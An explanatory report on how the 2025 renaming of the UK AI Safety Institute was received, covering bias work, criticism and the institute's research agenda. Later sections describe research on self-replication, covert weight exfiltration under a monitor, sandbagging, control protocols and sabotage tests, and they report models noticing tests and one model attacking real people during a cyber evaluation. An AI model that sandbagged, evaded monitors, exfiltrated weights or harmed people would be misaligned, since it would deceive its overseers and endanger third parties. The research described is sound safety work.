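# How the renaming of the UK AI Safety Institute was received

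## What changed in February 2025, and what did the government say would stay the same?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI models, often before release, and look for ways to reduce the dangers they find. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, replaced "Safety" with "Security". His department announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and Kyle said that its work would not change. Civil society groups, AI safety campaigners, journalists and companies gave very different accounts of what the new name meant and why the government had chosen it. Most of them spoke within a day or two, some before Kyle's speech.

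### The institute before the renaming

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the institute. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, argued that the country should not leave AI developers to mark their own homework. He promised a state body that would explore every kind of risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The government launched the institute a week later, on 2 November 2023, during the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, in which the government had already invested £100 million. The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which later announced the new name. In July 2026, ministers broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet.

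*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding policy paper, set four priorities for testing. One was "dual-use capabilities", meaning abilities that could help a malicious person with cybercrime, chemical or biological weapons, or large disinformation campaigns. Another was "societal impacts", which included psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, damage to democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The other two were testing how well models' safeguards held up under attack and looking for abilities that might let a system escape human control. The paper also included the sentence "Both AI safety and security are in scope", which bears directly on the later quarrel over the name.

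AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* described "human uplift" studies, which measure how much more harm a bad actor could do with a model than with existing tools such as internet search. It also described tests of AI agents, which are systems that make longer plans and use tools like web browsers with little supervision.

AISI had also committed staff and funding to the societal side of its remit. In its third progress report it announced that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, would join as a research director to lead "our societal impacts work". The whole institute then had 23 technical researchers. AISI also opened a grant programme for what it called systemic AI safety, the study of the wider social risks that come from using AI at scale rather than from the abilities of any one model.

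The institute had no legal power to make developers hand over a model. According to its founding paper, it was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. Developers shared information voluntarily, and still did in February 2025, when Kyle said in an ITN interview, reported by Brooksl, that companies were working with the institute "on a voluntary basis". A few days earlier he had told *The Times* that he meant to make testing before release compulsory for the top laboratories, as quoted in Transformer's 14 February newsletter, *The AI Security era has begun*. More than a year and a half later, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, still found the institute "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

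### Safety, security, misuse, loss of control

AI safety, in its broad sense, means preventing harm from AI systems, whether it results from accidents, design or malicious use. A model that gives an engineer wrong technical guidance is a safety problem even when no attacker is involved. People disagree about how broad the term should be. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) contrasted a broad definition with a narrower one that might leave out ethical concerns such as bias, where an AI system systematically treats some groups worse than others.

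AI security, in the narrow sense, means protection against hostile people, such as a thief trying to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm. In Munich, Kyle gave the example of a gang of fraudsters who used live deepfakes to impersonate bank officials on a video call and stole $25 million.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an advanced system, for instance because it copies itself to other machines and deceives the operators who try to intervene. This can happen without any hostile person being involved, so on the narrow definition it is not a security problem, and an institute devoted to security could drop it. British ministers used "security" more broadly, for severe risks of any origin, but a reader who saw the new name in a headline could not have known that.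 The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, published on the day of the announcement, illustrated the worry by comparing a focus on misuse alone to vetting a pilot and ignoring whether the plane is safe.

### From Paris to Munich

The renaming came at the end of a week of AI diplomacy. On Tuesday 11 February, US vice-president JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that no country would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025). He also warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

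Sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed the summit's declaration in favour of an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported the same day that Downing Street said Britain had not signed because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with harder questions about national security. A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

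These reasons did not satisfy everyone. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, found it hard to tell what the government disagreed with in the declaration. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal to sign put Britain's standing on AI safety at risk, while the trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the decision. Kyle said in the ITN interview that the main agreement had not dealt with the national security problems of cutting-edge AI, which he wanted the renamed institute to concentrate on.

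News of the new name got out on Thursday 13 February. Axios (2025) reported it, citing unnamed sources, and quoted Kyle calling AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress". Late that evening, Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) attributed the same words to a press release. The release that the government put online on Friday does not include them, and in it Kyle speaks of "the logical next step". Fortune (2025) also published on Thursday and included Birtwistle's objection to the dropping of bias. Some of the earliest reactions may therefore have been to wording that differs from the published version, and they came before Kyle had spoken in Munich.

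### Four government texts

Kyle announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on Friday 14 February. The government published his speech and a press release that day. On 24 February he made a written statement to Parliament and wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons committee on science, innovation and technology. The texts share whole sentences, so the differences between them are easy to find.

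The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, tied the new name to chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home office, the interior ministry, on subjects including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to explore uses of AI in public services and science. A different part of government, the Sovereign AI unit, had arranged the agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the release that the company would keep working with the institute to evaluate what AI can do. The release contains nothing about loss of control.

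In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". Near the end he warned that losing oversight and control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". He also reported institute findings that every model it had tested was vulnerable to attacks that evade safeguards, and that in 2024 models had for the first time reached PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions. He did not mention Anthropic.

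Ten days later Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from malicious users. He took the warning from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Kyle (2025) repeated the warning almost word for word in his letter to Onwurah. Both the statement to Parliament and the letter left out the sentence about catastrophe.

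| | UK government press release, 14 Feb | Kyle in Munich, 14 Feb | Kyle to Parliament, 24 Feb | Kyle to Onwurah, 24 Feb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and free speech | "will not focus on" them | scientists are "not deciding what counts as bias" | work "doesn't centre on" them | "will not focus on" them |
| Who handles bias instead | no mention | no mention | other DSIT programmes | other DSIT programmes |
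| Criminal misuse team | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Anthropic agreement | yes | no mention | no mention | no mention |
| Risks from the models themselves | no mention | yes | yes | yes |
| Losing control "catastrophic" | no mention | yes | no mention | no mention |
| Testing models "open or closed", from any country | no mention | yes | yes | yes |
| Continuity | work "won't change" | name matches what people expect | priorities "always focussed on" | name "better reflects" the focus |

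A reporter who read only the press release could reasonably conclude that loss of control was no longer on the list, but one who had heard the speech could not. Bias is not the focus in either text, but the texts differ on whether this was a change. "Will not focus" describes a decision about the future, while "doesn't centre on" describes how things already were. The second is also a weaker claim, since a body can do some work on a subject without centring on it. The release itself describes both change and continuity, as officials call the announcement a "reset" and Kyle promises that the work will stay as it is.

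### How well "won't change" holds up

Kyle told ITN that he was changing the name because he wanted "to be honest with the public" about what the institute did. In his months as minister, he had watched it examine the chemical, biological and radiological abilities of new models. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, backed him in the press release, writing that the institute had focused on security from the start.

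Kyle's claim is fair for the weapons and cyber work, which was in the founding paper and carried on. It is much harder to reconcile with Sunak's speech or the rest of the paper, which named biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things the institute would test for. Kyle's defenders could answer that a remit is only a plan, and that the staff may never have done much on bias. Even so, "always" is too strong, because the official priorities in 2023 included bias.

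The government was also slow to explain who would monitor bias now that the institute would not. Fortune asked, and had no reply by the time it published. On 24 February, Kyle said DSIT would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on technical and social remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI responsibly. As he described them, neither programme involves testing frontier models for bias before release, which the institute was in a position to do.

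The institute also changed the wording on its website. Politico compared the text before and after the announcement, and Transformer reprinted the findings the same day. The institute had given "societal impacts" as a reason for evaluating models, but changed this to "societal resilience". It removed references to AI creating "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare". It had also cited "public accountability" as a reason for its evaluations, and now wrote of keeping the public "safe and secure". Tech Brew also covered Politico's report, noting its view that the new language matched themes in Vance's speech.

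Edits to a website are weak evidence about what researchers do all day, but these are informative when read alongside the founding documents. In 2023 ministers had justified the institute partly by the need for "publicly accountable evaluations", and Sunak had promised to make its work available to the world. In Munich, Kyle said that the results of testing models from abroad could not be discussed in public and would go to allies. The founding paper had always allowed for secrecy where security required it, so this was more a change of emphasis than a reversal, but it was in the same direction as the website edits.

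The change from "impacts" to "resilience" also moved the focus from what a model does to people, and whether it treats some worse than others, to how well schools, banks or power grids can withstand the spread of AI. When AISI described the purpose of its Societal Resilience team, it cited chatbots that had influenced young people towards self-harm, AI tools undermining learning in schools, and agents that could destabilise financial markets. Much of the old societal remit therefore survived under the new name, including the psychological harm that ministers had listed in 2023. Summerfield was still a research director in November 2026. On the page that named him, AISI's examples of its research areas included cyber misuse, alignment, control, human influence and societal resilience, but not bias or discrimination.

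## Why did civil society groups object, and did industry agree?

Michael Birtwistle, associate director for law and policy at the Ada Lovelace Institute, made the fullest case against dropping bias from the renamed institute's work. He was responding only to the announcement, ten days before Kyle told Parliament who would handle bias instead. Meyer (2025) added his comments to Fortune's story, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, on 14 February, and Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quoted them at greater length.

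Birtwistle began with harm that AI already does. The International AI Safety Report had found that AI systems can amplify social and political biases, with discriminatory results. Ministers had committed to tackling such harms through the institute but had now cut bias from its scope, and he could not tell whether they still had "a plan to meaningfully address them, if not in AISI". After scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, he also saw a "real risk" that inaction would turn the public against AI, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. This warning appealed to ministers' own aims, since they wanted people to use AI more.

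He did not object to the new security work and called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable". But he worried about how much would now go unexamined, including AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

Both sides claimed public support. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", while Birtwistle had called it "out of step with what the public wants and expects", but neither cited a poll.

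The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects people, had a stake in the AI Safety Institute's remit. The UK government's founding paper for that body had listed the Ada Lovelace Institute among the organisations whose work its societal evaluations would build on. When the government narrowed the remit, the Ada Lovelace Institute lost a likely user of its research inside government.

### Evidence of bias, in a tax office and in chatbots

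Birtwistle returned to the Dutch scandal in October 2025, in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights published in *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. From 2013 the authority selected claims for officials to check using a risk-scoring program that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Harsh repayment rules caused much of the harm, but the program influenced whom officials investigated.

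The institute would probably not have examined such a program under either name, because it tests the most advanced systems, mainly general-purpose models. AISI's 2024 definition of advanced AI did include "highly capable narrow AI models", but a scoring tool for one country's benefit claims hardly fits that description. The Dutch case is good evidence that biased software can ruin lives, but much weaker evidence about what an institute that tests frontier models should do.

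Birtwistle's other example in October was closer to the institute's work. He told the committee that any company can now buy a tool that scans CVs, often built on a large language model. If that model is biased, the bias may reach every employer who buys a product built on it, and testing the model before release could catch the bias earlier than those employers could.

The institute had run a test of this kind. For the Bletchley summit in 2023, government researchers invented profiles of teenagers with different hobbies, school interests and personalities. They varied the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations and asked a language model, acting as the user's friend, to recommend a career. They chose careers because bad advice could cost a user money. When a teenager who liked French and History had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian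 4% of the time. For the same teenager with less affluent parents, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

They also repeated an earlier study of image generators using newer models. The pictures had improved, but the stereotypes persisted. A request for "a poor white person" still sometimes produced mostly non-white faces.

AISI called these demonstrations rather than robust evaluations, but they show that its work on bias went beyond policy papers. In February 2024, societal impacts was still one of four areas for testing before release. But AISI wrote that its next societal studies would pay particular attention to "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning AI's effects on people's minds and beliefs. The shift away from bias therefore began a year before Kyle's speech, under a Conservative government.

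Bias was also a small part of the institute's grants programme. In October 2024, ministers opened the programme, on systemic AI safety, with awards of up to £200,000 each. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* promoted it using the examples of deepfakes, misinformation and cyber-attacks. Meyer noted that the institute had also invited applications on AI that reinforces social biases in transport or emergency services. techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade association, expected the first awards in February 2025, the month the institute was renamed. Birtwistle was therefore right that the government had promised to work on bias through the institute. The institute had done a modest amount of that work, but other social questions were already displacing it.

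### What the government offered instead

Kyle answered on 24 February that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which had five weeks left to run, and through its work on AI assurance.

The Fairness Innovation Challenge was also older than the institute. According to Innovate UK's *Fairness Innovation Challenge*, it opened on 16 October 2023 and stopped taking applications that December. Innovate UK's *Applicant Briefing Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023) required every project to end by 31 March 2025, so the end was planned from the start and ministers did not cancel it. But the challenge could hardly take over the institute's work on bias, because the government had been funding both at once and the challenge was about to finish.

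The scheme was small. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), published that December, put the funding at just over £465,000 for four projects, slightly more than the value of two of the institute's own grants at their maximum size. The projects did produce some useful findings. A team at King's College London studied a model for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital patients, using more than 10,000 patient records, and found that it performed worse for people with short medical histories. Women were also under-represented in its training data. The Open University found varying levels of gender and disability bias in a system that predicts how well students will do.

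The project most relevant to the institute was about recruitment. Coefficient Systems, working with Bays Consulting, produced sets of eight CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. The team asked nine language models to rank the candidates for four jobs, and repeated each ranking 200 times. It found racial and gender bias, the direction of which depended on the job. One model tended to prefer women and black candidates for a human resources post, but men and Asian candidates for a senior software engineering post.

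DSIT concluded that all four projects had detected some bias. This slightly overstates the results, because the Alan Turing Institute's team found no significant gap between the Global North and Global South in the financial model it tested, although the model's performance was inconsistent. Even so, Kyle's chosen alternative found bias in language models, the kind of system the AI Security Institute examines before release.

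AI assurance has lasted longer. It is the work of checking that an AI system does what its supplier promises, often by an outside firm. In September 2025 DSIT published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan for the industry framed largely around the quality and growth of the British market. The plan included a consortium to build an assurance profession and an £11 million fund. Horton (2026) reported in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* that the government was putting £10.5 million into a centre at the National Physical Laboratory as a central part of that fund. According to techUK's *DSIT’s AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, the laboratory and AISI anchor the programme's work on innovation and measurement.

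This is a substantial sum and could one day pay for better tests of fairness. But an assurance market depends on customers who want to buy checks on AI systems, and job applicants rejected by a biased system are not among those customers.

Kyle also argued in his written statement that "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" was outside the institute's work. This argument has some merit. DSIT's own report on the Challenge explains that fairness has several mathematical definitions, suited to different situations, and that an organisation must first decide what a fair outcome would look like. Civil servants with laboratory skills have no special authority to make that decision for the country. But the career-advice test did not require them to make it. The researchers changed the parents' jobs, measured how much the advice changed, and published the numbers. Parliament, regulators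 or the company could then judge whether a difference of 80 percentage points was acceptable.

Onwurah's committee published Kyle's letter on 12 March 2025. Almost a year later, as a guest at a hearing of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, she put the question to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. That committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records his answer. Narayan, who warned that his account was second-hand, said that AI "increasingly had national security implications" and that ministers wanted the institute to keep them in mind. He added that the name had probably helped it to recruit certain kinds of people. He did not mention bias. His description of an institute that "increasingly concentrated" on national security also fits badly with Kyle's claim that its priorities had always been the same.

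Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, got closer to the gap Birtwistle had pointed to when she asked which regulators could block a risky AI system before anyone used it. Narayan named the conditions on automated decision-making in a 2025 data law, and said that most other regulators check compliance afterwards. He said equality law covers AI as it covers any other technology, and that the government had the AI Security Institute to understand models before release. These answers leave nobody to check models for bias before release, because the institute does not focus on bias and the bodies that enforce equality law mostly act later. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counted at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI and none devoted to it.

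### Training data, defence and the Anthropic agreement

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at Full Fact, objected on democratic grounds. He told The Independent that if the government lost interest in the data that companies use to train their models, it risked "outsourcing those critical decisions to the most powerful internet platforms". He wanted those decisions explored in public. Full Fact corrects false claims, so it has a direct interest in what models learn and repeat.

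The press release did not mention training data, but Dudfield's inference was reasonable. The founding paper had suggested that the institute might develop techniques for finding bias in training data, and platforms for the public to help train and assess models. An institute that does not focus on bias has less reason to develop either.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, was concerned about weapons and intelligence work rather than discrimination. The UK institute was to work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, just as AI companies were offering their models for national security. Khlaaf argued that such models introduce weaknesses that attackers can exploit, and that attackers may be able to extract sensitive data used in training. She welcomed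 signs that the institute might investigate, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead to these systems being judged safe too early.

She wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships", so restoring bias to the remit would not have satisfied her. The government had announced a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release as the institute's new name.

The institute was not a party to that agreement, but it answered to the same ministers as the unit that arranged the deal. Those ministers hoped to use Claude to improve public services while the institute tested it for dangers. A bad test result would have embarrassed a partner whose chief executive they had just quoted. The government had recognised the general problem in 2023, when it justified the institute by citing the need for evaluations "independent of commercial pressures".

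This concern is more serious because the institute has no legal powers, so a company that resented its findings could stop showing it unreleased models. When Onwurah asked Narayan whether he planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, he replied that its access to models before release was unparalleled and that he saw no reason to change its design. His point about access is fair, but it does not answer Khlaaf's worry about what a tester might give up to keep that access. Khlaaf gave no example of the institute going easy on a company, and the institute's December 2025 report provides some evidence that it does not. As Onwurah reminded the minister, testers got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

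### What the companies and their allies thought

In the press release, Dario Amodei welcomed the chance to put Claude to work in government but expressed no view on the new name or on bias. His only promise about the institute was to continue evaluating AI capabilities with it "in order to ensure secure deployment". He had a commercial interest in good relations with a government that might become a large customer, although Meyer reported that the agreement was not exclusive and that the announcement gave no financial terms.

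The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank friendly to industry, was less polite. Its *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) appeared on the day of the announcement. In it Ayesha Bhatti, the Center's head of digital policy for the UK and EU, said that rebranding the institute "achieves little". She wanted it to become an "AI Solutions Institute" that would advise on putting AI to use, arguing that France, China and the United States were all now more interested in adoption. The Center's position is unsurprising, since it belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose stated mission is to speed up innovation.

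Bhatti said that the institute's focus had "always been primarily on extreme risks", such as biological weapons and cyber threats. With the word "primarily", that is about right, since three of the four testing areas in 2024 concerned misuse, autonomy or safeguards. She and Birtwistle agreed that the institute was giving up a commitment to consider bias and disinformation, but she thought the commitment had never amounted to much, while he could not see what would replace it.

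Axios spoke to two people in the security industry, and both were doubtful. Chris Sestito, founder and chief executive of HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, did not think anyone could neatly separate problems of bias from problems of dangerous content. He feared that safety would become a dispute about censorship, as moderation had on social media, even though safety also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. He also called everything done so far "largely ineffective".

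Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, which organises outside hackers to find flaws in its clients' systems, pointed out that some work usually classed as safety, such as stopping AI from generating images of child sexual abuse, seemed to be continuing in Britain. Both companies gain business if customers take a broad view of what needs testing, but their practical point still holds. A hacker who tries to make a model misbehave may find a security hole, a dangerous answer or a prejudiced one, and hackers had already begun to test for safety and security together.

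None of these people defended dropping bias from the institute's remit on its merits. Industry responses ranged from silence on the subject to impatience with the renaming as a whole.

### Social research under the new name

The institute kept studying how AI affects people. AISI's website features a set of large experiments, published in *Science*, on how conversational AI persuades people. In April 2026 its Human Influence team reported that the way a user phrases a question affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A week later AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft that included research on societal resilience.

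After Kyle had left the technology department, Mando Rachovitsa, an associate professor of human rights law at the University of Nottingham, published the most developed legal criticism. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, she credited Britain with building the best-resourced institute of its kind but accused it of abandoning AI safety. She wrote that the British institute and its American counterpart "now focus only on security risks", and that the new research agenda left little room for work on societal resilience or human influence. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the institute's persuasion study in *Science* and its Human Influence team.

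Rachovitsa's argument about the institute's wording is stronger. The institute removed "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability" from its website and replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience", a term she called obscure. She argued that governments which erase this vocabulary also weaken the principles of fairness, non-discrimination and accountability that they endorsed in OECD and UNESCO recommendations. Those recommendations are not treaties, and a research body can leave out a subject without its government breaking a promise. But people would need the removed terms to complain of unequal treatment. A study of persuasion can test whether a model is able to change a user's mind without testing whether it treats rich and poor users alike.

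Ministers prefer to act on risks that someone has demonstrated. Her best argument was her reply that risks stay speculative unless somebody researches them. For example, the idea that a chatbot would steer a poorer teenager away from diplomacy was only a guess until government researchers ran the career-advice experiment.

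## Did the new name mean less work on catastrophic risk?

Several of the first news stories said the new name meant less work on catastrophic risk. Meyer wrote in Fortune that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok", and he asked its chair, Ian Hogarth, why. The story went online at one minute past midnight on Friday, London time, before Kyle had spoken in Munich.

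MLex's *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) interpreted the news the opposite way, though it appeared in the same minute. The matching times suggest that DSIT had sent reporters its press release in advance and asked them to hold it until midnight. MLex, which reports on regulation for business readers, described a broader institute that would watch for fraud and child sexual abuse as well as existential risks (threats to the survival of humanity). Meyer took the release's omission of loss of control to mean that the institute was dropping the subject, while MLex assumed that the new work on crime was in addition to its existing work.

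Other outlets worked from the same text. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* still described Kyle's speech in the future tense, and Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* described him as speaking "ahead of" the conference. The Computing article went furthest, reporting that the institute would drop its focus on "bias, free speech and the risks of AI" and turn to cybersecurity and crime. That cannot be right as written, since crime committed with AI is one of the risks of AI, and the same article included Kyle's promise that the work would not change.

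Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* used the heading "AI Safety Is Dead, Long Live AI Security" and described the institute as dedicated to countering cyber threats. It mentioned Munich but quoted Kyle from the release. It left out chemical and biological weapons, which the release listed first.

Catastrophic risk includes those weapons as well as loss of control over AI. A group that used a model to build a biological weapon could kill a very large number of people, and ministers never suggested dropping work on that risk. The disagreement was about loss of control, where Kyle's speech contradicted the early reports. Fortune updated its story on Friday but kept the line about AI running amok.

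### How AI safety advocates read it

Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, rejected the pessimistic interpretation the same day, calling the change "a refocus on catastrophic and existential risks". He wrote that there had been overwhelming pressure in 2023 to treat bias and ethics as part of AI safety, and that combining them had made it harder to make progress on safety. He argued that politicians who disliked one part of a broad package would block all of it. He considered bias very important but "politically intractable in the near future", and he expected others to start saying "security" too.

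His example of politicians defeating a package was the Republicans in the United States, and the argument fits Congress better than Britain. Kyle did not need Republican votes to fund the institute, although he did need American companies to keep sharing their models. The work on bias also had not stopped the institute from testing models for weapons and cyber abilities.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, drew the opposite conclusion from the government's list of threats. It objected that everything on the list had "a clear perpetrator", which left out malfunctions. An AI system running a water supply, a power grid or a trading floor could fail disastrously without anyone intending harm. The Center compared this omission to vetting the pilot and ignoring the plane. It added that AI systems had already deceived people strategically and resisted shutdown. The Center was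 right that an institute confined to that list would miss both accidents and loss of control, but the list came from a press release, and the Center treated it as the whole remit.

MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, reported a more patient view from Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group. Carson did not mind what the government called the institute, but said "the work needs to go on". He thought that safety and security "go hand in hand", but did not predict whether the institute would keep working on both.

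Hogarth came closest to answering Meyer's question. In a comment Transformer published on the Friday, he said the threat was "not just bad actors" and that the institute still took seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

Hogarth chairs the institute but does not run its experiments, and Fortune, Infosecurity Magazine, Computing and Transformer quoted none of the scientists who do. Heidy Khlaaf, a technical researcher outside the institute, responded in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, but her concern was the use of AI models in defence. The UK institute's staff gave a detailed account of their plans in May.

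### The research agenda

According to techUK (2025), the government released the institute's research agenda on 6 May 2025. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists cyber misuse and criminal misuse among its priorities, as expected from the February release. It also has separate sections on autonomous systems, control and alignment, and most of the work in those three concerns risks that could arise without anyone acting maliciously.

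The autonomous systems team studies whether a model could escape its operators. It had built a set of 50 tasks that break self-replication into smaller skills. In one, the model has to do a legitimate job while secretly copying out a model's weights, and a second AI system watches for signs of the theft. The team also planned tests for "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly so that its testers underestimate it. A model might do this only when it notices it is being tested, or until a date by which it expects testing to be over.

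Control research is the study of how to stop a model from doing damage even if it is untrustworthy. The team concentrates on AI systems used inside the companies that develop them, because those systems may have access to sensitive code. The agenda sketches how a company might argue that an AI agent would not leak the company's data. The argument would fail unless the company could show that its testers had drawn out the model's full ability to steal data, that the safeguards worked as well in daily use as in the test, and that it had extrapolated cautiously from the test to daily use.

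Alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend, so that they do not attempt harm. The team began with honesty, because a system that deceives its overseers can hide its other faults. It hopes to prove mathematically that a system will be honest if its training has fully converged, and then to collect separate evidence that real training does converge.

One candidate is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge questions too complex to judge alone. According to the agenda, debate has a serious flaw, because a dishonest debater can quickly produce a tangled argument that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute. The staff were optimistic about finding a solution but expected it to depend on strict assumptions.

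The agenda's stated aim is to keep AI systems honest "as they scale past AGI to superintelligence". In a post the next day, UK AISI's alignment team wrote that it worked on systems that pursue seriously harmful courses of action outside human control, and that "No known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI". *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, another UK AISI post under the new name, named both misuse and the possibility of developers losing control of highly intelligent systems.

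The institute's agenda addressed the Center for AI Policy's other worry, ordinary malfunction, less fully. Under societal resilience, the agenda includes unreliable outputs that endanger health, AI embedded in critical national infrastructure, and markets made unstable by interacting agents. This list covers several of the Center's examples, but the institute called the work a new activity for 2025 and planned to begin with interviews, case studies and data on how people use AI. The institute could learn from interviews that a water company relies on a model, but someone would still have to test whether the model is fit for the job.

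### Money and staff

Spending is better evidence of priorities than an agenda, which is only a plan. On 30 July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at over £15 million, with grants of up to £1 million each and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon. The institute's earlier grants for systemic safety were for up to £200,000. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, warned that misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control".

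In the same release, Kyle wrote that keeping AI systems acting in people's interests was "at the heart of the work the Institute has been leading since day one". His department's press release five months earlier had not mentioned the subject, which largely explains why Fortune thought the Institute had dropped it.

By 20 February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, and a second round was due that summer. The £27 million is more than fifty times what the Fairness Innovation Challenge, Kyle's alternative for work on bias, had spent on its four projects.

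OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, and Anthropic is also a backer. The institute was raising research money from companies whose models it tests, although Khlaaf had wanted evaluation kept apart from industry partnerships. The grants pay for outside research and not for the institute's own tests, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

Staff numbers are less informative. In October 2026 AISI's home page reported over 100 technical staff, compared with 23 technical researchers at the time of its third progress report. The page listed alignment and control among the institute's purposes but did not break down staff numbers by team. The institute has clearly grown, but we can't tell from the total whether the share of staff working on loss of control has risen or fallen.

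### Tests for sabotage, and an accident

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has a chapter on loss of control. It plots models' scores on simplified versions of two worrying activities, copying themselves across computers and carrying out AI research, and on the basic skills that come before them. The next chapter is called "Societal impacts", the phrase the institute had replaced on its website in February.

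Unlike those tests of capability, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) examined whether models would sabotage safety research when given the chance. The researchers placed four models from 2025 in a simulated AI company as research assistants. A second AI system simulated the human user and the results of the assistant's commands. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the type of task, whether the assistant worked alone, and whether the assistant was itself the model being studied. In some scenarios, a model was asked to help weaken its own tendency to preserve itself.

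They found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some cases, but human reviewers checked a sample of these and judged them all false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work, but they did so openly, so a user could at least see it.

The two Claude models also sometimes remarked that they might be in a test. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases and the early version of Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Souly and colleagues acknowledged that their tests could also miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of escaping detection.

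Three months later, in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during the institute's own cybersecurity tests. Those people had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) called it a serious incident, although it caused no real-world harm.

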